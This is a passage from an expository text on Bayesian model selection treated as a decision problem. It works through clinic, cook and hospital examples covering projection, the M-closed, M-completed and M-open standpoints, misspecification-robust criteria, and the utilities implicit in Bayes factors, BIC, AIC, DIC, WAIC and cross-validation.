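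The reference model's parameters are uncertain, and a single value of θ for the smaller model loses that uncertainty. To preserve it, analysts commonly take many draws from the reference model's posterior. For each draw, they find the smaller model's parameters that give the closest predictions, and they keep all the resulting parameter values. This can be slow with thousands of draws and many candidate models. Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018), in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems*, speed it up by grouping similar draws into clusters and doing this once per cluster. McLatchie and colleagues recommend using a few clusters while searching for a model and more for the final predictions.

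Fitting a model to a reference model's predictions can work better than fitting it to the data, because the reference model has filtered out some of the noise. Piironen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 30 observations and 500 variables, of which 150 are relevant. The outcome is a hidden signal plus random noise, and each relevant variable is a noisy version of the same signal. When they rank the variables by their correlation with the outcome, the relevant and irrelevant ones overlap heavily, but correlations with the reference model's predictions separate them much better. In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015), projected models predicted better on average than models fitted directly to the data, and their performance varied less from one simulated data set to the next.

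Projection depends entirely on the reference model, and Vehtari and Ojanen warn that if that model is overfitted, the comparison will favour overfitted candidates. The projected parameters are also easy to misread. They are the values that best reproduce the reference model's predictions, and they differ from what the analyst would believe if the smaller model were true. In the body fat example, the coefficient for one measurement may include part of the contribution of a dropped measurement. This is fine for prediction but misleads anyone who reads the coefficient as an effect.

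### Averaging over simulated outcomes

Outside textbook cases, the integrals rarely have an exact solution. Analysts replace them with averages over simulated outcomes. If ω⁽¹⁾, …, ω⁽ˢ⁾ are S random draws from the belief model, then

ū(M_k) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s u(â_k, ω⁽ˢ⁾)

Stan's *Example decision analysis*, part of the manual for a widely used Bayesian statistics program, shows the procedure for choosing between actions. A commuter has recorded the cost and duration of 200 trips to work and must choose between walking, cycling, public transport and a cab. She values her time at $25 an hour, so the utility of a trip is −(cost + 25 × hours). A $3 bus ride that takes half an hour has a utility of −15.5. The program draws a set of parameters from the posterior, uses them to simulate one trip by each means of transport, and calculates each trip's utility. After many repetitions, the average for each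 means of transport approximates its expected utility, and the commuter picks the one with the highest average. The program draws new parameters each time because a single best estimate would leave out her uncertainty about how long the trips take on average.

To compare models, the analyst uses draws from each candidate to choose an action and draws from the belief model to score that action. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) lists several losses for which the best action is easy to find. For squared error, the best prediction is the average of the candidate's draws, and for absolute error it is their median. When errors in one direction are worse, as with the hospital's beds, it is a percentile of the draws. For other losses, a computer has to search for the best action.

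The closer the models are, the more draws are needed to rank them. For the clinic at c = 0.2, the difference in expected loss is 0.05. With 1,000 simulated patients, the standard error of that difference is about 0.007, which is small enough to rank the models. The difference in log score is only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.012 for the same 1,000 patients. It would take roughly 30,000 patients for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Extra draws reduce only the simulation error, so if the clinic is mistaken about the risk for type A, simulating more patients will not correct the mistake.

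The draws may also come from an approximation. Calculating the posterior exactly is often too slow for complicated models, so programs substitute a simpler distribution that resembles it. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues point out that an approximation can be good overall but poor in the region that matters for the decision. At c = 0.2, moving a risk from 0.60 to 0.55 would not affect the clinic's treatment decision, but moving one from 0.22 to 0.18 would. The researchers include the utility when fitting the approximation, which consistently improved decisions in their experiments. But the approximate beliefs then depend on the utility, so an analyst who wants to try a different value of c has to fit the approximation again.

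## Whose beliefs enter the calculation if every model may be wrong?

The clinic's calculation started from the beliefs that 10% of type A patients and 60% of type B patients are sick. Analysts rarely have such figures, and if every candidate model may be wrong, they can't get them from any single candidate. They still need a distribution p(ω | D) to calculate expected utility. Bernardo and Smith's three standpoints differ in whether this distribution comes from the candidates taken together, a separate belief model, or the data alone.

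### M-closed: averaging the candidates

Under M-closed, the analyst's beliefs about ω are the model average, which gave the cook 8.4%:

p(ω | D) = Σ_j p(ω | D, M_j) p(M_j | D)

The weights come from Bayes' theorem,

p(M_j | D) ∝ p(M_j) ∫ p(D | θ_j, M_j) p(θ_j | M_j) dθ_j

where p(M_j) is the probability she gave the model before seeing the data, and the integral is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. The expected utility of choosing M_k becomes

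ū(M_k) = Σ_j p(M_j | D) ∫ u(â_k, ω) p(ω | D, M_j) dω

In words, she evaluates M_k's action under every candidate and weights the results by the candidates' probabilities.

The weights can depend heavily on the width of a prior, even when one candidate is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a parameter with a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, when the data place it between −1 and 1. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 100 hardly affects the model's predictions, but it divides the model's odds relative to any other model by roughly 10. If the model had been as probable as a single rival, its probability would fall from 50% to about 9%, and the rival's would rise to about 91%.

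A bigger problem arises when no candidate is true. Suppose the clinic starts to see a third type of patient, C, of whom 25% are sick. M_1 gives all these patients a risk of 10%, and M_2 gives them 40%. If the clinic starts with equal weights, the averaged risk is initially 25%, which happens to be right. Each sick patient multiplies the odds in favor of M_2 by 4, and each healthy one multiplies them by 2/3. One sick and three healthy patients therefore multiply the odds by about 1.19, so the odds keep growing.

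| Type C patients seen | Number sick | Probability of M_2 | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 5 | 70% | 31% |
| 100 | 25 | 99% | 40% |

The clinic's beliefs get worse as it learns more. If needless treatment carries a loss of c = 0.3, the clinic should not treat type C patients, but after 20 patients it starts treating them all, which adds 0.05 to the expected loss for each one. Yao and colleagues state that when none of the candidate models is true, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the one closest to the real process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here that is M_2, although an equal mixture would predict perfectly.

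Vehtari and Ojanen have trouble finding cases where the M-closed assumption, that the true model is among the candidates, literally holds. Their example is a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data. Analysts can also adopt the assumption without noticing. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), readily available software for model averaging typically gives every candidate equal prior probability, based on this assumption.

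Still, Vehtari and Ojanen think it is often reasonable to act as if one believed the assumption, because model averages have predicted well in practice. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the M-open standpoint as more realistic for economics, but quotes an argument Edward George made in 1999 that averaging can still improve on a single selected model when every candidate is wrong. A richer set of candidates can better approximate a process outside it. The clinic went wrong because it had only two candidates, both far from the truth. With a third that put the risk at 20%, the averaged risk after 100 patients would be about 20%, and the clinic would correctly leave type C patients untreated. So treating the problem as M-closed seems defensible when the candidates are varied enough that the best-fitting one would lead to roughly the right action. The analyst can't know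 this in advance, but she can check the average's predictions against new data.

### M-completed: a separate belief model

Giving a model a 77% probability of being true is odd when one is sure that it is false. Gutiérrez-Peña holds that such probabilities make no sense outside the M-closed standpoint. Under M-completed, the analyst instead builds a richer model, M_*, that expresses what she believes, and uses its predictive distribution p(ω | D, M_*) in the integral. She does not have to assign probabilities to the candidate models, because choosing one is an action, as in the clinic's original calculation.

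Authors disagree about what this standpoint assumes. Yao and colleagues, who call it M-complete, say a true model exists outside the candidate list. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* drops the idea of a true model and keeps only the reference model. The calculation is the same either way, because the analyst can only use the beliefs she has.

Gutiérrez-Peña's own belief model avoids choosing a formula for the data. He uses a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over whole probability distributions instead of over a few parameters. The analyst supplies a starting guess F_0 and a number a_0 that says how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations with observed frequencies F̂, her distribution for the next one is

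(a_0 F_0 + n F̂) / (a_0 + n)

Suppose earlier studies suggest a 10% risk for type C patients, and the clinic gives this estimate the same weight as data from 20 patients. After seeing 25 sick patients in 100, it believes the risk is (2 + 25)/120, or 22.5%. At c = 0.3, the clinic would leave these patients untreated if it used M_1, with an expected loss of 0.158, and treat them if it used M_2, with an expected loss of 0.233. M_1 is the better choice, although the M-closed calculation on the same data gave M_2 a probability of 99%.

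If a_0 is zero, the starting guess drops out and the observed frequencies become the belief model. With the log score, the expected utility of M_k is then

ū(M_k) = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | D, M_k)

which is its average log score on the data already seen. This is convenient, but it has awkward consequences. A clinic that had seen ten healthy patients and no sick ones would believe that the next patient could not possibly be sick. The formula also flatters flexible candidates, because it scores them on the same observations that the analyst used to fit them.

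Vehtari and Ojanen warn that a poor belief model gives poor estimates of expected utility. More data will not necessarily help. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the effect of a bad prior fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. The posterior settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its intervals do not contain that value as often as they should.

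Suppose the hospital's belief model fixes the week-to-week standard deviation of demand at 10 beds, when it is really 20. With a flat prior on average demand, the hospital's 95% intervals for that average will contain the true value only about 67% of the time, whether it has 20 weeks of data or 2,000. If average demand is 100, the hospital will also settle on preparing about 113 beds, when the correct number for its costs is 126.

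One remedy Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' theorem, which gives the data less weight. Setting w to 1/4 would make the hospital's intervals for average demand about the right width. But the model would still assume that demand varies by 10 beds around that average, so with plenty of data the hospital would prepare about 113 beds, as before.

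Jewson also gives a justification for updating a model that one knows to be wrong. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q(θ) that minimises

E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term measures how badly the parameters predict the data under the log score, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. Neither term requires the model to be true. Anyone who thinks this is the right trade-off can accept the posterior, but the log score has shaped the beliefs it expresses before anyone applies the clinic's or the hospital's utility.

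An analyst can sometimes catch a bad belief model by comparing two ways of updating it. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compared the standard posterior with one designed to predict well, using sensor readings to estimate how fast seismic waves travel at different points. The two posteriors were almost identical when the model had the sensors in the right places, but clearly different when it had them in the wrong places. In the second case, the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but more uncertain than the alternative in the central region, so widening it everywhere would not correct for the misspecification.

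### M-open: data in place of a belief model

Sometimes the analyst has no belief model she trusts, perhaps because she lacks the time or expertise to build one. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns against building one anyway and treating the problem as M-completed, since the result may approximate a true model that does not exist. Under M-open, she sets aside some observations, uses the rest to find each candidate's action â_k, and averages the utilities of that action over the m observations she held out:

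ū(M_k) ≈ (1/m) Σ_j u(â_k, ω_j)

Suppose the clinic holds out 100 type C patients, and 25 of them turn out to be sick. M_1's policy of treating nobody misses 25 cases at a loss of 0.7 each, an average of 0.175 per patient. M_2's policy of treating everyone treats 75 healthy patients at a loss of 0.3 each, an average of 0.225 per patient. M_1's average loss is lower, so the clinic can choose it without stating a risk.

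This still estimates an expected utility, for the same reason that averaging over the commuter's simulated trips did. The draws here are real patients from the same process that will produce the next patient, so the average approximates the expected utility under that process. According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), the analyst still relies on the candidate models for inference and prediction but makes minimal assumptions when assessing them.

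Holding out data leaves less for fitting, so analysts often use leave-one-out cross-validation instead. They leave out each observation in turn, find M_k's action from the rest, and score it on the one left out:

ū(M_k) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i u(â_k(D without y_i), y_i)

Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that the gap between this average and the Bayesian expected loss shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Their proof covers squared error, absolute error and the log score, for independent observations that are not too prone to extreme values. It applies to M-complete problems, where there is a predictive distribution for the average to converge to. It does not apply to M-open problems as Le and Clarke define them, because they use a stricter definition than Bernardo and Smith, in which one cannot conceive of a true model and so there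 is no such distribution. Most applied work seems to need only the weaker definition, in which a real process exists but nobody can write it down.

Stacking uses the same idea to replace model averaging. It chooses the model weights that make the combined forecast score best on left-out observations, and Yao and colleagues recommend it for the M-open case. For the type C patients, stacking gives M_1 and M_2 half the weight each, and so predicts a risk of 25%.

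M-open methods fail when the future differs from the data. If the risk for type C patients rises to 35% next year, treating them becomes the better policy, but the clinic could not have predicted the rise from the held-out sample. A belief model could have included a doctor's expectation that the disease would spread. Small samples are also noisy. With 100 held-out patients and a true risk of 25%, the comparison would favour M_2 about one time in ten.

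### When to trust a full posterior

Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, use the M-open approach to decide how much of a model to believe. They study models made of modules, such as one for air pollution, fitted to monitoring station readings, and one for illness, fitted to health records. The full posterior uses all the data to update every parameter, so if the illness module is wrong, the health records can distort the pollution estimates. An alternative is to "cut" the feedback, so that the pollution estimates inform the illness module but not the other way round.

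Jacob and colleagues choose between these options by treating each one as a candidate distribution for the parameters. They apply the two-stage calculation to each candidate, using the real process instead of a belief model. They prefer a utility suited to the problem, but use the log score by default. They estimate the expected log score by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and adding up the scores.

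A posterior can predict worse than the prior, even though it uses more data. Jacob and colleagues give a simple example. In their model, observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Before seeing any data, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. If the data actually follow that distribution, this first prediction is perfect. As data accumulate, the posterior for θ narrows to 0 and the predicted variance falls to 1, although the true variance is still 2. The clinic's averaged risk for type C patients moved away from the truth in a similar way.

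In one experiment, the researchers generated 100 good observations with a mean of 0 and 1,000 biased ones with a mean of 1. The model allowed for bias, but under its prior the bias was probably no more than a couple of tenths. The full posterior therefore put the mean of the good data at about 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. It predicted the good data worse than the first module alone, and even worse than the prior. Of the paper's three other examples, one concerns human papillomavirus and cervical cancer in 13 countries, and another concerns the effect of a treatment in simulated data. In the table, higher scores are better, and only differences between scores for the same data matter.

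| Experiment | First data set: first module alone | First data set: full posterior | Second data set: full posterior | Second data set: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | −144.5 | −165.0 | −1,423.2 | −1,443.4 |
| Virus and cancer | −64.8 | −74.9 | 11,285.1 | 11,176.0 |
| Treatment effect | −632.9 | −664.4 | −646.2 | −648.7 |

The first module did better alone in every case, but the full posterior predicted the second data set better than the cut version did. Someone who only wants to predict the second data set should therefore not use the cut. For researchers who want to interpret the parameters, Jacob and colleagues propose first choosing the distribution that best predicts the first data set, then considering only options that preserve it. This led them to the cut in all three experiments in the table. The treatment example supports their choice. The simulated treatment had no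 effect, and the cut gave an estimate close to zero, while the full posterior gave a negative one despite predicting the second data set better. The rule works because it gives priority to what the parameters mean, which the log score on the second data set doesn't measure.

### A criterion that allows for misspecification

Some economists respond to doubt about every model by changing the decision rule. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider someone such as a policy maker who has several climate models and suspects that all of them are wrong. Let q_k be the distribution of ω under M_k, and let p be any distribution at all. They value an action by

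V(a) = min_p { ∫ u(a, ω) p(ω) dω + min_k C(p, q_k) }

For each action a, the decision maker finds the distribution p that minimizes the action's expected utility plus a penalty C, and V(a) is that minimum. The penalty is zero only if p is one of the candidate models, and it grows as p moves away from the nearest one. A bad scenario therefore counts for less the further it is from every candidate. She then takes the action with the highest V(a).

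If the penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the criterion simplifies to

V(a) = min_k { −λ log ∫ exp(−u(a, ω)/λ) q_k(ω) dω }

A smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. As λ grows without limit, this fear disappears and V(a) approaches the action's lowest expected utility among the candidate models. If there is only one candidate, this limit is the action's ordinary expected utility.

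For the cook, the candidates give a 5% and a 20% chance that the egg is rotten. Utilities are in eggs, as before.

| Action | Expected utility at the averaged 8.4% | V with no fear of misspecification | V at λ = 1 | V at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 5.49 | 4.80 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| Break into a saucer | 5.62 | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.86 |
| Throw away | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

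The saucer remains best until λ falls below about 0.19. At that point the fear is strong enough that the cook throws the egg away, even though under both models the risk is far below the 70% at which doing so would maximize expected utility.

Unlike the standard rule, the criterion evaluates each action under its own set of beliefs. At λ = 1, the worst case gives a 99% chance of a rotten egg for the bowl and 40% for the saucer. Using the bowl risks a greater loss, so its worst case is further from the models. The criterion also ignores how probable each candidate model is. If the cook added a model with a 90% risk of a rotten egg, throwing the egg away would become the best action even if the cook had no fear of misspecification, however badly that model fitted the record of 18 good eggs.

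Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms, as Savage did for expected utility. The main change is to the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one action to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. They keep only a weak version, which concerns mixtures with certain outcomes, and show that a somewhat stronger one would rule out any concern about misspecification. They add an axiom of caution, under which the decision maker chooses a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every candidate, after allowing for misspecification. Someone who rejects that axiom has no reason to judge actions by the most pessimistic candidate. A Bayesian might also reply that doubts about the models belong in the belief model, where data can correct them, whereas λ expresses an attitude and the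 axioms don't determine how large it should be.

The paper also outlines a less cautious version, which averages over the candidates instead of taking the worst. With weights μ_k, it is

V(a) = Σ_k μ_k { −λ log ∫ exp(−u(a, ω)/λ) q_k(ω) dω }

As λ grows, this becomes expected utility under the model average, which for the cook is the first column of the table.

The decision maker believes that no candidate is true, so these weights cannot be probabilities of truth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead interpret μ_k as the probability that M_k is the best approximation to the truth among the candidates. Under this interpretation, one can coherently assign probabilities to models one knows to be false, but the usual formula may still calculate them incorrectly. For the type C patients, M_2 is the closer model in Kullback–Leibler divergence whenever the true risk is above about 23%. With a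 flat prior on the risk and 25 sick patients in 100, the probability that M_2 is closer is roughly 75%, compared with the 99% that the M-closed calculation gave.

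## What utilities do the standard criteria assume?

Analysts who rank models by a standard criterion rarely state a utility, but most of these criteria maximise one, at least approximately. For Bayes factors and BIC, the utility depends on whether the chosen model is the true one. For AIC, DIC, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, it depends on how well the model predicts new data.

### Naming the true model

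Suppose that one candidate is true and that ω is its identity. The analyst gets a utility of 1 for choosing the true model and 0 for choosing any other. The expected utility of choosing M_k is then

ū(M_k) = Σ_j u(M_k, M_j) p(M_j | D) = 1 × p(M_k | D) + 0 × [1 − p(M_k | D)] = p(M_k | D)

so the best choice is the most probable model. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, call this a natural and simple strategy for anyone who treats p(M_k | D) as a measure of a model's "truth". Vehtari and Ojanen point out that this zero-one utility ignores how well the models predict. It doesn't even tell the analyst what to predict once she has chosen.

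Suppose three models of next month's sales have the following probabilities and predictions.

| Model | Probability | Predicted sales | Squared distance from 16.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 0.40 | 10 | 39.1 |
| M_2 | 0.35 | 20 | 14.1 |
| M_3 | 0.25 | 21 | 22.6 |

M_1 is the best choice under the zero-one utility. Under squared error, the best choice is the model whose prediction is closest to the mean of the analyst's beliefs. If she believes that one of the three models is true, that mean is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 21 = 16.25. M_2's prediction is the closest to this mean, and M_1's is the furthest from it.

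M_1 is the most probable model only because M_2 and M_3 share the probability of sales near 20. An analyst who treated those two as a single model would give it a probability of 0.60. The zero-one utility gives a nearly correct model the same value as a badly wrong one, so the choice can depend on how finely the analyst divided the list of models. This utility is reasonable for deciding which of three people wrote a letter, but not for deciding how much stock to order.

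### The median probability model

The same problem arises in regression, where each candidate model uses a different subset of the available variables. In 2004, Maria Barbieri and James Berger found a rule for choosing one subset for prediction. For each variable, they add up the posterior probabilities of all the models that include it. They keep the variable if the total is at least one half and drop it otherwise. The resulting model is called the median probability model.

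Vehtari and Ojanen explain that this is the best single model under squared error if the analyst judges predictions against the model average, the variables are orthogonal, and the list of candidates contains the resulting model. Orthogonal variables are uncorrelated, so with suitable priors, adding or dropping one does not change the estimated coefficients of the others.

To see why the rule works, let b_j be the coefficient of variable j and π_j the total probability of the models that include it. The coefficient is b_j in those models and zero in the rest, so its average is π_j b_j. The coefficient differs from this average by (1 − π_j)b_j if the variable is included and by π_j b_j if it is left out, so including it is better when π_j is above one half. Because the variables are orthogonal, the squared errors add up, and the analyst can decide about each variable separately.

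Suppose the model with variable C alone has a probability of 0.40, the model with A and B has 0.35, and the model with A alone has 0.25. Each variable's total probability is then 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.40 for C, so the median probability model is A alone. If the conditions hold, this model has the lowest expected squared error of the three, although it is the least probable. Variables in real data are usually correlated, so the rule is usually only a rough guide.

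### When one mistake is worse than the other

The zero-one utility also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let M_0 say that a treatment has no effect and M_1 that it has one. Suppose that wrongly choosing M_1 has a loss of K_I and wrongly choosing M_0 has a loss of K_II. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the expected losses as K_I p(M_0 | D) for choosing M_1 and K_II p(M_1 | D) for choosing M_0. M_1 is therefore the better choice when

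p(M_1 | D) / p(M_0 | D) > K_I / K_II

This is Kadane and Dickey's rule for the case in which all mistakes of the same type are equally bad. If the two types are also equally bad, the rule selects the more probable model. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) derives the same rule for someone who thinks that refuting a valid scientific theory is much more harmful than failing to reject an invalid one. If it is ten times as harmful, she should reject the theory only when the odds against it exceed 10 to 1.

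*Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) also assigns utilities to correct decisions. In its example, a researcher gets 1 for claiming a real discovery, −1.5 for claiming a false one, 0.5 for correctly making no claim and −0.5 for missing a discovery. A false claim scores 2 less than the right decision, and a missed discovery scores 1.5 less. The researcher should therefore claim a discovery when the odds in its favour exceed 2/1.5, a probability above 57%. A common convention is to claim a discovery only when the data favour it by 10 to 1. If both hypotheses were equally probable at the start, this threshold is right only for someone who thinks a false claim is ten times as bad as a missed discovery.

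*Familial inference* (2022) adds the option of not deciding. A wrong choice has a loss of 20 and no decision has a loss of 1, so choosing a hypothesis is worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above 95%. With these losses, none of the three sales models is probable enough to choose.

### Bayes factors and BIC

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data were under two models. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write its role as

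posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The cook's 18 good eggs had probability 1/19 under M_1 and 1/64 under M_2, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.4 in favour of M_1. If the models start with equal probabilities, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, so choosing the model it favours maximises expected zero-one utility.

With unequal starting probabilities, the two rules can disagree. If the cook had given M_1 a starting probability of 20%, the posterior odds would be 3.4 × 0.25, or about 0.8, so M_2 would be slightly more probable even though the Bayes factor would still favour M_1. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) makes this distinction and prefers minimising expected posterior loss.

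Choosing by the Bayes factor alone maximises expected utility if the reward for correctly naming M_k is 1/p(M_k), where p(M_k) is the model's starting probability. The expected utility of naming M_k is then p(M_k | D)/p(M_k), which is proportional to p(D | M_k). The cook would get 5 for correctly naming M_1 and 1.25 for correctly naming M_2. It is hard to think of a decision with rewards like these, but a scientist may reasonably report the Bayes factor so that readers can use their own starting probabilities.

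Calculating a Bayes factor requires a prior for each model's parameters and an integral that is often difficult. BIC avoids both:

BIC(M_k) = −2 log p(D | θ̂_k, M_k) + d_k log n

Here θ̂_k is the parameter value that fits the data best, d_k is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. Smaller values of the criterion are better, and half the difference between two models' values approximates the logarithm of their Bayes factor. For the cook, both models fit perfectly with a rate of zero, so only the penalties differ. M_2 has one more parameter, so its value is larger by log 18. Half of that is 1.45, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.2, compared with the exact 3.4. The approximation is fairly close, considering that the sample is small and the usual derivation doesn't cover a best-fitting rate at the edge of its range.

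Kass and Raftery warn that BIC does not give the correct Bayes factor even in very large samples. The ratio of the approximate value to the exact one need not approach one, although the error on the log scale becomes small compared with the logarithm of a large Bayes factor. The approximation is much better for a prior that contains about as much information as a single observation. Anyone who picks the model with the lowest BIC therefore acts roughly as if she had that prior, equal starting probabilities for the models and a zero-one utility. She also has to decide what counts as an observation; in survival studies, some statisticians count deaths instead of patients.

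### The log score

Under the log score, the expected utility of choosing M_k is

ū(M_k) = ∫ log p(ω | D, M_k) p(ω | D) dω

Adding and subtracting log p(ω | D) inside the integral gives

ū(M_k) = ∫ log p(ω | D) p(ω | D) dω − ∫ log [p(ω | D) / p(ω | D, M_k)] p(ω | D) dω

The first integral is the score the analyst expects if she reports her own beliefs, and it is the same for every candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from her beliefs to M_k. Maximising the expected log score therefore means minimising this divergence.

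The divergence is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for any positive number x. Setting x = p(ω | D, M_k)/p(ω | D) and averaging over the analyst's beliefs shows that minus the divergence is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The clinic with two types of patient expects a score of −0.499 from reporting its own beliefs, and the divergence is 0.036 for M_1 and 0.041 for M_2.

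One argument for the log score is that a score should encourage honest forecasts and depend only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Vehtari and Ojanen cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that only the log score does both, apart from changes of scale. The argument suits somebody reporting a forecast to unknown readers. The clinic has no reason to accept the second requirement, because its concern is which patients it treats.

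The log score also leads to the Bayes factor, without assuming that any model is true. The probability of all the data under a model is a product of predictions, each made from the observations before it:

p(D | M_k) = p(y_1 | M_k) × p(y_2 | y_1, M_k) × … × p(y_n | y_1, …, y_{n−1}, M_k)

For the cook's M_1, this is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 18/19 = 1/19. The logarithm of the product is a sum of log scores, so Kass and Raftery can interpret a log Bayes factor as the difference between two models' total predictive scores.

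Those scores include predictions made with almost no data. M_1 predicted a 50% chance that the first egg was rotten, which came entirely from the flat prior. That prediction is no longer useful to the cook, who wants to know about the nineteenth egg. Vehtari and Ojanen note that the first few terms can dominate the total when the priors are vague and the models flexible. The Bayes factor favors models that predict well while the user is still learning from the data, but most users want to know how well a model will predict from now on.

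### AIC, DIC, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

These four criteria estimate the expected log score for new data. All except leave-one-out cross-validation start with the average log score on the data used for fitting, then subtract a penalty because this average is too high an estimate. Published versions often multiply the result by −2n, so smaller values are better.

AIC uses the best-fitting parameters:

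AIC = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | θ̂_k, M_k) − d_k/n

A simple case shows where AIC's penalty comes from. Suppose n observations have a known variance of 1 and the analyst estimates their mean by the sample average. The expected average squared error is (n − 1)/n on the data she used, because the estimate was fitted to them, and (n + 1)/n on new data. These differ by 2/n, and the log score falls by half the squared error, so the average log score is expected to be 1/n higher on the old data than on new data. This difference is AIC's penalty for one parameter. The general derivation requires a large sample and a candidate model close to the process that produced the data.

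DIC replaces the best-fitting parameters with their posterior mean θ̄, and the number of parameters with an effective number:

d_eff = 2 { log p(D | θ̄, M_k) − E[log p(D | θ, M_k)] }

where the expectation is over the posterior. The effective number can be much smaller than d_k when a prior ties the parameters together. In *Penalized Loss functions for Bayesian Model Choice*, Plummer (2009) notes that DIC equals AIC for simple models with uninformative priors.

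DIC estimates how well the analyst would predict if she treated θ̄ as the true parameter value. This plug-in prediction ignores her uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose the hospital has four weeks of data on bed demand, a flat prior for the average and a known weekly standard deviation of 10. The average then has a posterior standard deviation of 5, so the predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 11.2, but the plug-in prediction uses 10. If the hospital used the plug-in prediction to prepare for the 90th percentile of demand, it would prepare one or two beds too few.

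The plug-in prediction also depends on how the analyst writes the model. The cook could describe the risk for old eggs by its probability θ or by its log-odds, log[θ/(1 − θ)]. These descriptions are equivalent, but their posterior means correspond to different risks. After three good eggs and a flat prior on θ, averaging θ gives a risk of 20%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 13.8%.

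Sumio Watanabe's WAIC avoids this by scoring the full predictive distribution. Its penalty is the posterior variance of log p(y_i | θ, M_k), averaged over the observations. Vehtari and Ojanen explain that WAIC also works for mixture models and neural networks, in which many parameter values can give the same predictions and the theory behind AIC and DIC fails. Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no penalty, because it never scores a prediction on an observation used to make it. In large samples, it gives the same answer as WAIC.

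All four can be calculated by hand for the part of M_2 that concerns the three old eggs.

| Criterion | Risk used to predict | Average log score | Penalty | Estimated log score for a new egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0% | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| DIC, averaging the risk | 20% | −0.223 | 0.054 | −0.277 |
| DIC, averaging the log-odds | 13.8% | −0.148 | 0.203 | −0.352 |
| WAIC | 20% | −0.223 | 0.063 | −0.286 |
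| Leave-one-out | 25% | −0.288 | none | −0.288 |

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation nearly agree even with three observations. DIC gives two different answers for the same model and data. AIC evaluates an unreasonable prediction, since a single rotten egg would give it a log score of minus infinity.

Plummer treats the penalty as an adjustment for using the data twice, and finds that DIC's penalty can be too small. DIC's penalty adds up each observation's contribution to the effective number of parameters. For linear models with known variance, Plummer shows that a contribution of h should count as h/(1 − h). This barely changes a contribution of 0.05 but doubles a contribution of 0.5, which can occur when an observation largely determines its own parameter.

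Sparse data also cause problems for WAIC and leave-one-out. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) favors cross-validation over criteria based on point estimates, but it gives an example with one observation per group in which WAIC and a fast approximation to leave-one-out greatly understate how well the model predicts.

Cross-validation also works with a utility like the clinic's, and Vehtari and Ojanen describe penalties similar to those of DIC and WAIC for smooth utilities other than the log score.

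### Finding the true model or predicting well

AIC and BIC differ only in their penalties. BIC is consistent, which means that if one candidate is true, the probability of selecting it approaches one as the sample grows. AIC is not consistent, but its worst-case prediction error is smaller in large samples. One might therefore look for a penalty that combines these advantages.

Suppose n observations have a variance of 1. A simple model sets their mean to zero, and a larger model estimates it by the sample average ȳ. The larger model adds 1/n to the expected squared error of a prediction because the estimate is noisy. The simple model adds the square of the true mean. AIC selects the larger model when nȳ² is above 2, and BIC when it is above log n, which is 9.2 for a sample of 10,000. The table scales the added error so that always using the larger model gives a value of 1.

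| True mean | AIC selects the larger model | BIC selects the larger model | Added error with AIC | Added error with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% of the time | 0.2% | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 72% | 15% | 1.64 | 3.79 |

If the mean is exactly zero, BIC is better at both tasks, since AIC selects the larger model 16% of the time however much data there is. But if the mean is 0.02, BIC usually selects the smaller model, which is false and predicts worse than the larger one. With more data BIC would eventually detect a mean of 0.02, but some smaller mean would then cause the same problem. BIC's worst added error, measured in multiples of 1/n, keeps growing with the sample size, while AIC's stays bounded.

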